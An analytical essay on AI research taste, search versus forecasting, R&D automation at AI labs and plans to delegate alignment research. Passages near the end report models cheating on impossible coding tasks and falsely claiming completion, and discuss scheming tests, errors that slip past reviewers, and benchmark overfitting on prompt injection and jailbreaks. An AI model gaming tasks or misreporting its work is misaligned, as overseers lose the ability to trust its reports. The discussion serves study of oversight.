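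Another difference is that the August agents had plenty to start from even without a human idea. Four other agents, each covering a different area, had written them a survey of existing methods. When Chen and colleagues removed internet access in a test on sycophancy, agents scored 29.4% with the survey and 20.7% without the survey. They did only one run of each kind, and scores vary a lot between runs, but a broad survey could plausibly serve the same purpose as the April directions.

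Finally, agents may converge because they have found what works. The August problems had well-known remedies, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one of them, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Teams that explored more broadly did not score higher. When Chen and colleagues accepted only ideas that another model judged surprising, the resulting method was much safer under audit for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

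Neither study can separate these explanations. The survey and the well-known remedies seem the most likely reasons, because together they would give every team a good start. Agents may also usually overtake the best human idea within a working day, in which case starting with it would make little difference after two days. That idea could still be very valuable to someone who can make only three attempts.

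### The arithmetic of searching and forecasting

Simple arithmetic shows when many attempts can make up for poor judgement. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, and someone tries several ideas at random, measures the quality of each perfectly, and keeps the best. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the average quality of that best idea, in standard deviations above the average idea, as 1.16 for 5 tries, 1.27 for 6 and 2.51 for 100. The returns diminish quickly, and doubling the number of tries from 100 to 200 raises the result only to 2.75.

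Suppose a forecaster reads 100 ideas and runs only the most promising one. If the forecasts have a correlation of r with true quality, quality rises on average by r standard deviations for each standard deviation in the forecast, so the chosen idea's expected quality is r × m(100). With a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.25, about the same as the best of six blind trials, so anyone who can run six trials doesn't need this forecaster.

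The same formula applies to a search with an imperfect score. If the score has correlation c with what the researcher wants, the top-scoring of n ideas has an expected true quality of c × m(n).

| How the idea is chosen | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| Best of 6 blind trials, perfect score | 1.27 |
| Best of 100 blind trials, perfect score | 2.51 |
| Forecaster's favourite out of 100, correlation 0.5 | 1.25 |
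| Forecaster's top 6 out of 100, then the best of these by trial | about 2.1 |
| Best of 100 trials, score with correlation 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Best of 100 trials, score with correlation 0.3 | 0.75 |

The case for search is strong when trials are cheap and the score perfectly measures an idea's quality, but forecasting still makes each trial more valuable. If the forecaster picks six ideas to test, the best of them is about as good as the best of 35 picked at random. Running 29 fewer trials saves about $290 if each costs $10, and about $29 million if each costs $1 million.

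A poor score hurts results more than a lack of taste. If the score has a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, 100 trials give a worse result than three trials with a perfect score. At that correlation, it would take about 40,000 trials to match the forecaster's single choice. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 improves the result as much as increasing the number of trials from 100 to about 1,400.

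Drug discovery may be a real example of this problem. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) tried to explain why the cost of developing each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratories became vastly faster at making and testing molecules. In their model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a laboratory test and the outcome in patients can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in the number of candidates screened. They suggest that researchers used up the diseases they had good tests for and were left with worse tests for the rest. This is only a hypothesis about why costs rose, but it shows that a field can make its trials much cheaper and still get less out of them.

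The same arithmetic applies to the August study, in which agents had about 150 methods per problem against four human ideas and won on all seven problems. If the human and machine ideas were equally good on average and each attempt was independent, the agents would have a 97% chance of winning on any one problem and about an 82% chance of winning on all seven. Their sweep is therefore no evidence that they had better ideas. Even if the average human idea were one standard deviation better, the best of four would average 2.0 standard deviations above the machine average, compared with 2.65 for the best of 150 machine methods.

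Diminishing returns may also explain another of the study's findings. The agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, which Chen and colleagues linked to the greater variety of ideas early on. But m(37) is already 80% of m(150), so blind trials with constant variety would produce the same pattern if the average method achieves nothing.

These calculations assume that agents don't learn from earlier trials, which understates the value of search. They also assume that trials are independent, which overstates it when agents converge on similar ideas. If half of the variation in quality is between families of methods, 100 trials within a single randomly chosen family are only about as useful as 16 independent trials.

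### What the view needs

The first requirement is that trials be quick. The April agents could train a model in under two hours, and the August agents in about 30 minutes. But some alignment failures may appear only when a model has worked on a task for days, and researchers might need many such runs to measure them reliably. For these cases, Chen and colleagues propose training models to forecast which experiments will succeed, so that agents can spend their time on the most promising ones. In effect, they expect taste to matter again when trials are slow.

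The view also depends on a trustworthy score, and the August study shows how easily a score can mislead. When a team optimised for only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model is processing), its best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect result. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. In a larger test with jailbreaks, three teams each optimised for a different benchmark, and on average almost none of the improvement carried over to the other benchmarks.

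Using several benchmarks helped, but the score was still least informative among the top methods, which are the ones a search chooses from. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for each of two problems, ranging from the bottom of the ranking to the top. For prompt injection, the middle-ranked method improved results by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. For deception, the middle-ranked method did at least as well as the winner. With so few methods, this could be chance, or the small models may have had little room left to improve. But if the pattern holds more widely, much of the effort spent raising a decent score to an excellent one is wasted.

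### Taste in designing the score

An obvious reply is that search shifts the need for taste to designing the score. Anthropic largely accepts this, since it expects evaluation to replace generating ideas as the main bottleneck. Similarly, Wen and colleagues think the central task will be to find measures that agents can optimize without overfitting.

The August study needed plenty of this kind of judgement. The researchers chose which failures to study and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every candidate benchmark. They also had to anticipate what the benchmarks would miss. In a week-long run on a larger model, they rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The highest-scoring method scored 48.0 but failed this check, and the best method that passed scored only 21.6. Without the check, the researchers would have selected a model that looked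 much safer but was less useful. Their checks still missed some harm. In the main runs, the reported methods made models worse at following detailed instructions on all ten problems, by about 10 to 12 percentage points on five of them. These methods passed the check on general abilities because it could detect only larger losses.

Researchers could still make far fewer judgments of taste if they only had to design the score. The agents proposed 1,601 methods for ten problems, and the researchers had to design only one set of benchmarks for each problem. A researcher who is good at designing scores could therefore direct far more work than one who chooses every experiment. But a flaw in the score affects every trial, whereas a poor choice of experiment wastes only one, and the flaw may go unnoticed because scores keep improving.

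Machines might eventually design the scores as well. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Someone would still have to notice the failure first, and Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are so rare or recent that no benchmark for them exists. Anthropic also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as how well a researcher has scoped a project. Burns and colleagues caution that current models learned from text written by people, so human-level performance may be unusually easy to draw out of them, and methods that succeed at this may fail with knowledge that no person has.

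Searching for a good score also leads to a regress, because an agent comparing 100 candidate scores needs another measure to tell which one best tracks the real aim. A slower test that uses more resources can sometimes provide that measure, as the audits did for the August benchmarks. For work that nobody can score reliably, extra trials only make it easier to find something that looks good.

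## The view that people will keep choosing while machines speed up the rest

Research could become much faster even if people kept making all the choices. In Anthropic's "conservative reading" of its own evidence, Claude never acquires good taste but does most of the work that follows a choice, so each researcher can direct far more work.

Recent history supports this view. Since Owen's 2024 interviews for Epoch AI, agents have taken over much of the coding that used to take up researchers' time, but people at the leading companies still set the direction. Progress may also be fast without machines that have taste. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, people could make the few big decisions and machines could do the rest.

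### What researchers at OpenAI hand over

OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026, coding agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. By October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises the company's November report.

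The estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without help also rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. But researchers changed what they delegated over the same period, so part of the rise may come from their getting better at picking tasks that suit agents.

Success rates vary widely between kinds of work, which can't be seen from the averages. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users, is a matter of execution rather than taste. Some of the work people still do at OpenAI is therefore ordinary engineering that agents can't yet do reliably, and agents could take over more of it by getting better at coding, without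 any improvement in taste.

Long tasks still need a lot of human steering. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is only indirect evidence about taste, because an intervention might correct a bad research decision or just supply a missing file path.

In the November report's interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas, so not all of the people who still choose what to work on expect to keep that role.

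### The bottleneck formula

When one part of a process gets faster, the parts that don't will limit the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, a share s of that time goes into choosing, and machines make everything else k times faster. The project now takes s + (1 − s)/k, so

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If choosing takes a tenth of a project's time and machines make the rest ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time, a speed-up of about 5.3. Choosing then takes up more than half of the new total. Even infinitely fast machines could remove only the other 0.09, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10.

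| Share of time spent choosing | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

This is bad news for alignment research if it needs more judgement than capabilities research does. Suppose, using invented figures, that choosing takes 30% of the time in alignment research and 5% in work that aims at a benchmark. Machines that make execution ten times faster would then speed up the benchmark work about two and a half times as much as the alignment work. If they made execution 100 times faster, the ratio would be about five, so alignment would fall further behind as the machines improved.

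Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work, which by the same formula implies a maximum speedup of between 11 and 100 times. Yet in its conservative reading, people still set directions and judge results while a 100-person company does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people. A gain of 100 times would require these human tasks to make up at most 1% of the original work, and a gain of 1,000 times at most 0.1%. Anthropic also expects the acceleration to compound, but as long as the human share stays fixed, each further improvement in execution adds less. The acceleration can keep compounding only if people also spend less time on each choice.

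Measured gains are still far below these ceilings. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The best outside estimate comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

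If execution really had become eight times faster, an overall speed-up of 1.9 times would mean that about 46% of the original work had not sped up at all. Choosing is unlikely to take that much time. Part of the difference may come from waiting for computing power, and part may arise because writing more code doesn't always lead to equally more progress.

OpenAI's staff seem to value agents at a similar rate. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. To break even, the remaining 60% would have to be about 1.7 times as productive.

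### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that researchers stop choosing during execution, which is too pessimistic. On average, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. In the example above, someone who plans the next project while agents carry out the previous one could finish a project every 0.1 units of time instead of every 0.19. Each project would still take 0.19 from start to finish, but the researcher's output would reach the ceiling of 10. This works best when projects are independent. In the honesty project from the first section, nobody could have chosen the length control before seeing the first results.

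The formula overstates the speed-up because it holds the time spent judging results fixed, while faster execution encourages people to produce more results. Suppose half of the 10% spent choosing goes into judging results, and researchers now run four times as many experiments per project. Judging grows from 5% to 20% of the original time, other choices still take 5%, and execution takes 36% (four times 90%, divided by ten). The total is 61%, so the speed-up falls from 5.3 to 1.6 and its ceiling falls from 10 to 4, though the extra experiments may be worth having.

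At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once agents wrote more of it, and staff now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Checking takes effort even in fields with clear standards of correctness. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. In alignment research, a comparable mistake might be a badly designed honesty test, which could take much longer to find.

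Finally, the formula counts only time, but a bad choice also wastes computing power. A laboratory with enough computing power for 100 large training runs a year can still do only 100 if agents prepare each run ten times faster. It will learn more only by choosing better runs, so faster execution makes good taste more valuable where computing power is scarce. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but its supply of computing power had also grown, so agents alone don't explain the record.

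### Taste as a multiplier on experiments

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built this idea into a mathematical model of AI progress, which it describes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the model, automating coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, while automating taste makes it better at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The main equations are:

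X = (α·c^ρ + (1 − α)·l^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R = T × X

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

E = C × S

X is experiment throughput, which depends on the computing power available for experiments (c) and the supply of coding labour (l). Both are adjusted for diminishing returns, and α sets their relative weight. Research effort R is X multiplied by taste T. S is software efficiency, or how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and β measures how much harder S becomes to improve as it rises. Effective compute E, the model's main measure of AI capability, is training compute C multiplied by S.

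The modellers set ρ at about −0.155. Because ρ is negative, throughput has a ceiling even with unlimited coding labour, much as in the bottleneck formula. They are very unsure how high that ceiling is. Their 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times, which would correspond to a bottleneck of between 50% and 0.5% of the work.

Taste has no such ceiling at the human level. The modellers give the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, so the better researcher gets as much from one experiment as the median researcher gets from 3.7. Each standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. An AI system's taste rises by a constant number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles, and can pass the best human's, up to a distant limit.

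A simplified version of the model shows how much depends on this assumption. Hold experiment throughput and training compute constant, and let taste double m times for each doubling of software efficiency. Then T is proportional to S^m, and

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β+m)

so each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the one before. If people keep all the choices and their taste stays the same, m is 0. If m is greater than β, the doublings come faster and faster, which the modellers call a taste-only singularity.

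In the modellers' median case, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. That corresponds to m ≈ 0.79β in the simplified version. The table uses β = 1 for illustration and a starting speed at which the first doubling with fixed taste takes a year.

| Taste | First doubling of software efficiency | Each later doubling | Time to a 32-fold improvement |
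|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the human level (m = 0) | 12 months | Twice as long as the last | 31 years |
| Rising as in the median case (m = 0.79) | 9 months | 16% longer than the last | 5 years |
| Rising faster than ideas get harder to find (m = 1.1) | 8 months | 7% shorter than the last | 3 years |

The first row makes the conservative view look worse than it should, because companies keep buying computing power. If experiment throughput grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually does too, even with fixed taste. So this view allows rapid progress as long as throughput keeps growing, but it rules out self-reinforcing acceleration.

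In 38% of the modellers' simulations, taste alone makes doublings speed up. The modellers say many of their parameters are intuitive guesses, so this figure deserves little confidence. They estimated how quickly AI taste improves from how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on other measures. The rows with rising taste therefore depend on the assumption that taste will follow other capabilities, which the conservative view doubts. The model also uses a single number for taste, so it can't represent tactical taste improving while strategic taste doesn't.

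The modellers themselves have doubts about how they combine the taste of different researchers. In the model, AI systems replace every researcher whose taste is worse than theirs, and the company's taste is the average across all humans and machines. In a laboratory of three people with tastes of 0.7, 1 and 3.7, the average is 1.8. An AI system with a taste of 1.2 would replace the first two and raise the average to about 2.0, and one with a taste of 4 would replace all three and raise it to 4. But if the best researcher already sets the direction for everyone, the laboratory's effective taste was 3.7 from the start. The first system would then add nothing, and the second would improve taste by only 8%, even though the average more than doubles.

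The modellers intended to replace the average but ran out of time. They think a faithful version would be much more complicated because it would have to track a separate experiment budget for each person and AI system. They also leave out the possibility that human and machine taste complement each other, for example if models propose experiments that people would have missed and people reject the foolish ones. That omission matters because the conservative view expects this kind of cooperation.

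Progress could be dramatic even if taste never becomes superhuman, according to a simpler model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with the AI Futures Project's 33. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032, and in most of its simulations research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. By the bottleneck formula, a 300-fold gain is possible only if at most a third of a percent of the original work stays at human speed. People could still have the final say, but they would make very few of the decisions themselves.

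METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report objected that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. A company that waits for models to acquire taste before preparing for much faster research may prepare too late.

### Limits of the models, policy and habit

People might keep choosing because models choose badly, because companies forbid models to choose, or because nobody has asked models to. The best evidence for the first reason comes from Anthropic's test of tactical taste, which used real research sessions from early 2026. At 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a detour, Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, models' suggestions were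 better only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic added the second set to check whether the judge, another copy of Claude, was biased towards the models. Together the two figures also give a rough idea of whether a researcher should let the model choose the next step. If w is the share of decisions that resemble the detours, the model's suggestion is better in 0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) of cases. This exceeds half only when w is above 68%, and few good researchers are wrong that often. But a suggestion that was only as good as a strong human move would not have counted as better, so the 20% makes the models look worse than they are. The models tested are also older than those now in use.

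People also keep some of the work clearly as a matter of policy. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision, and people there decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that uncertainty about alignment means "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", where recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors. OpenAI's chief scientist has likewise called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). These reasons for keeping people in charge would remain even if models had excellent taste, since a model could choose experiments well and still pursue aims that nobody wanted.

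OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a study of more than 1,800 scientists published in November 2026, found that 68% had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, and that scientists stayed involved after delegating tasks. So models already supply some of the options from which people choose. Scientists' involvement adds little if they would have accepted a model's first suggestion anyway, but usage figures don't show how often that happens.

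Company statistics can't settle the question either. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure weights tasks by how long they take people. The figure could therefore approach 100% while people still chose every project, and it would barely change if Claude made those choices too.

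A company could learn more from a direct test in which agents and researchers chose experiments separately on equal budgets. If the agents did much worse, the models' ability would be the limit. If they did as well, people would still be choosing the experiments only because of policy or habit.

A policy that people choose the research directions may also weaken without anyone changing it. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day supervising agents would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work at OpenAI's August rate, and under 11 minutes at its October rate. As that time shrinks, people may still approve every direction but increasingly rely on the agents to tell them which ones are worth pursuing.

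## Plans to delegate alignment research, and the objection that its judgements cannot be checked

Some people want to hand the choices in alignment research to machines, because AI may soon greatly speed up work on capabilities, and people working without AI might then be too slow to find out how to make the resulting systems safe. The plans differ in how many decisions machines would make, but they all rely on people being able to recognise good alignment research once a machine has produced it. Critics reply that people can't do this for the judgements that matter most, so delegated research could go badly wrong while appearing to go well.

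### From a minimal viable product to an automated researcher

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested that people might never solve the whole alignment problem themselves and could aim instead for a "minimal viable product". This would be an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to help align its more capable successors. Machines would propose ideas, perhaps a million of them, and do much of the work of carrying them out, while people judged which ideas were any good. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) names automated research as one of three parts of OpenAI's approach, along with training on human feedback and using AI to help people evaluate models' work.

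OpenAI turned the idea into a programme called Superalignment in July 2023, under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, the team had four years to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. A human-level researcher chooses problems and decides when to drop them, so machines would eventually make strategic decisions. Leike left in May 2024 over concerns about OpenAI's safety priorities, according to Longterm Wiki, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. The closure is weak evidence about the plan, because the team never had time to test it. Leike moved to Anthropic and co-wrote the April 2026 study of AARs.

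The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked out the idea in most detail in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which defines an alignment MVP as AI labour that safely performs "all the cognitive tasks involved in alignment research" at least as well as top human experts. Those tasks include every decision in a project, even the choice of problem. But an alignment MVP doesn't require hand-off, Carlsmith's term for the point at which people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. Machines could run the research while people read the results and stepped in only when they noticed a problem. This oversight would rarely slow the work, but it would protect only against problems people could notice.

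OpenAI announced its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 in a livestream in autumn 2025. The Information reported that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026. OpenAI says it has reached the intern level, which it defines as carrying out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system needs some tactical taste but no strategic taste. The 2028 system is meant to work under human supervision, which could mean anything from people choosing each project to people approving a machine's whole research programme. OpenAI concedes that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that alignment may not keep pace with capabilities.

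### Is judging research easier than producing it?

Some work is clearly easier to judge than to produce. Anyone can verify a digital signature in a moment, but forging one without the secret key is practically impossible. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claims that academic research, including alignment research, is also easier to judge than to produce. In his 2022 proposal, Leike also argued that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they won't adopt good proposals from other people either, so having humans do the research would not avoid the problem.

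This second argument shows that human research needs evaluation too, but not that machine research is as easy to evaluate. Carlsmith points out that people who judge a colleague's work usually know something about how the colleague produced it. They may have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to find the answer and not just to please them. They have less such evidence about a machine, so they have to rely more on the research itself.

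Judging research proposals can be much easier than producing them and still not be reliable enough. Suppose that one proposal in 100 would work, and that a team of reviewers accepts 90% of the proposals that would work and 5% of those that wouldn't. From 10,000 proposals, the team accepts 90 good ones and 495 bad ones, so only 15% of the accepted proposals are good. Having a second team with the same error rates review the accepted proposals would raise that share to 77% if its mistakes were independent of the first team's. But if both teams overlook the same flaws, the second review removes none of the 495 bad proposals.

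Rejecting good proposals matters much less than accepting bad ones, because machines can write more. Given about 100 good proposals and 10,000 bad ones, reviewers who accepted only 10% of the good and one in 10,000 of the bad would accept about ten good proposals and one bad one. The plans therefore need reviewers who almost never accept a bad proposal, and reviewers could fall short of that even if judging proposals is easier than producing them.

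Leike (2026) acknowledged in a post on X that most alignment research "requires research taste when evaluating". If machines produce the research and people judge it, those people still need taste, and they need to agree with each other more than experienced safety researchers currently do.

### Carlsmith's sequence from experiments to concepts

Carlsmith's answer is to start with the research that people can evaluate best. He sorts research by how people can check it.

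| Kind of research | How people check it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a measurement improved | Reducing how often a model flatters its users |
| Normal science | Test predictions by experiment, or check the mathematics | Finding that training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Identifying a new kind of threat, or judging an approach that nobody can test yet |

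The classification depends on how people can evaluate an idea, not on how much insight it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science here because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where disagreements persist. Much of the strategic judgement in alignment research falls into the conceptual category.

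The sequence starts with automating empirical alignment research. Researchers would then use large amounts of this automated labour to improve two ways of evaluating work that experiments can't test. In the first, AI systems help people find flaws in the output. In the second, people assess the process that produced the output by studying how the model behaves on other tasks and what happens inside it. With better methods of both kinds, people could begin to trust AI systems with conceptual research.

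Carlsmith suggests several experiments for the middle stage. Developers could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce those results with the model's help. Success would mean that the method had helped people get correct answers in a field they couldn't judge unaided. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether a method helps people find them, or have models forecast events that happened after their training data ended. These experiments would show which methods help, but they can't directly measure performance on a blind spot that all experts share, because somebody has to know the right answer or plant the mistake.

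The first stage is already under way. Anthropic found that automated researchers have succeeded on alignment problems that have a score, and they also do much of the surrounding work. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that by the end of 2025 Claude wrote almost all of the research code at Anthropic and did most of the transcript reading. Claude models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also passed the alignment team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. Leike still thought that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste might become the bottleneck.

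The sequence is most doubtful where empirical work depends on conceptual judgement from the start. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. AI can suggest ways to make a concern precise, but Africa thinks it can't yet replace human judgement about whether the precise version captures the original concern, and that this is unlikely to change within 18 months of March 2026. If so, machines could quickly answer thousands of questions that don't address the original concerns.

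Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances, so people could do the early conceptual work themselves. But he accepts that the safety case for such a system, the argument that it is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual. Someone has to combine many experimental results into one estimate of risk before trusting the system with conceptual research, and people are worst at checking that kind of judgement.

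### Errors that reviewers don't see

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that such an estimate could be catastrophically wrong even if no model deliberately sabotages the research. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess whether the next is safe. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the next generation to join the research workforce and help assess its own successor. One mistaken assessment could therefore undermine all the later ones.

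Bowkis and colleagues' first premise is that alignment research contains hard-to-supervise tasks, such as inferring from a model's behaviour in safe situations how it would behave in dangerous ones. They cite the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, as evidence that scientists can be badly wrong about such inferences. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, and physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example shows that a whole field can share an error and that a good experiment can expose it. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that alignment lacks safe experiments of this kind.

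Steering a body of research is another such task, though Bowkis and colleagues mention it only in a footnote. Whoever steers has to judge whether each direction deserves more work and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. This is probably hard to supervise, because the results of one direction don't show what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere, and gaps in coverage are easy to miss because they produce no results. A manager could read every paper by a thousand agents, find no mistakes, and still not know that all the agents had ignored the most dangerous failure.

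Training on human approval makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a model's research contains 200 errors and reviewers would notice 100 of them. Training penalises only the errors reviewers notice, so it might remove 95 of those 100 and none of the others. The research is now better, with 105 errors, but reviewers notice only five of them. If they still believe they catch half of all errors, they will estimate that ten remain.

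Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why machine errors may escape review more often than human ones. A reviewer might not think to look for mistakes that people rarely make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model taking it. Agents also produce more than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for anyone to follow. If agents also design the metrics, those may have flaws that are equally hard to spot.

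Evidence from existing models is only suggestive. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports from April 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Both models are now out of date. More importantly, somebody caught these errors, so the figures show that models produced work that only looked finished, but they don't show that such work gets past careful reviewers.

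### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. Ten independent papers would be strong evidence, but these may all be worthless if the theory is wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance that the model is scheming is 20% before any research, or odds of 1 to 4. Each paper reports a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. There is also a probability q that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers would be just as reassuring about a scheming model. After n papers,

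odds of scheming = (1/4) × (q + (1 − q)/2ⁿ)

If q is 0, ten papers reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. If q is 10%, they reduce it only to about 2.5%, which is about 100 times as high. Another thousand papers based on the same theory could not bring it below 2.4%. At that point, only research that tests the theory or doesn't rely on it helps, so a large body of work needs someone with enough strategic taste to notice its shared assumptions.

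Agents may share more assumptions than human researchers do. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, and different models may have inherited biases from the same reward model. Using models from several companies would probably help, though many learn from similar text and from people with similar opinions.

Readers who know roughly how unreliable machine research is can probably correct for this by trusting it less. Someone who knows that q is about 10% won't be overconfident after ten papers, or after a thousand. If readers all knew this, the usual result of unreliable research would be that millions of papers provide little more information than a few thousand, which would be disappointing but not catastrophic. But estimating q is itself hard to supervise, and a company eager to release a model has a motive to underestimate it.

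### Whether repeated attempts would expose the errors

Most sciences recover from mistakes because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues note that this correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are often easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, they argue, people might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after deploying a dangerous model, when it could be too late to correct the mistake.

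Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports a more hopeful view. Companies have released many models in small steps, so researchers have been able to fix problems as they appeared. Leike argues there that safeguards can improve incrementally along with the models. The alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment has turned out much easier than expected because people can fail at it many times.

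This reply is good when failures are small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice, as they mostly have been so far. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning or do something plainly deceptive. The disagreement is about whether failures will still be visible when they become dangerous. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, there should be more warnings, but we can't tell from a long series of successful fixes how many problems went unnoticed.

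### Wentworth's ignorant client

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is more pessimistic about the people who would be delegating. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects that people who delegate alignment research likewise won't know what to ask for or which answers make sense, however clever the expert is.

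They may also fail to choose a real expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who observed that a company run by people with bad taste can't make its products beautiful by hiring a great designer, because its managers can't tell which designers are great. With AI, the equivalent choice is which behaviour to prompt for or reward. Someone who can't distinguish expert alignment research from a good imitation can't reliably train a model to produce expert research.

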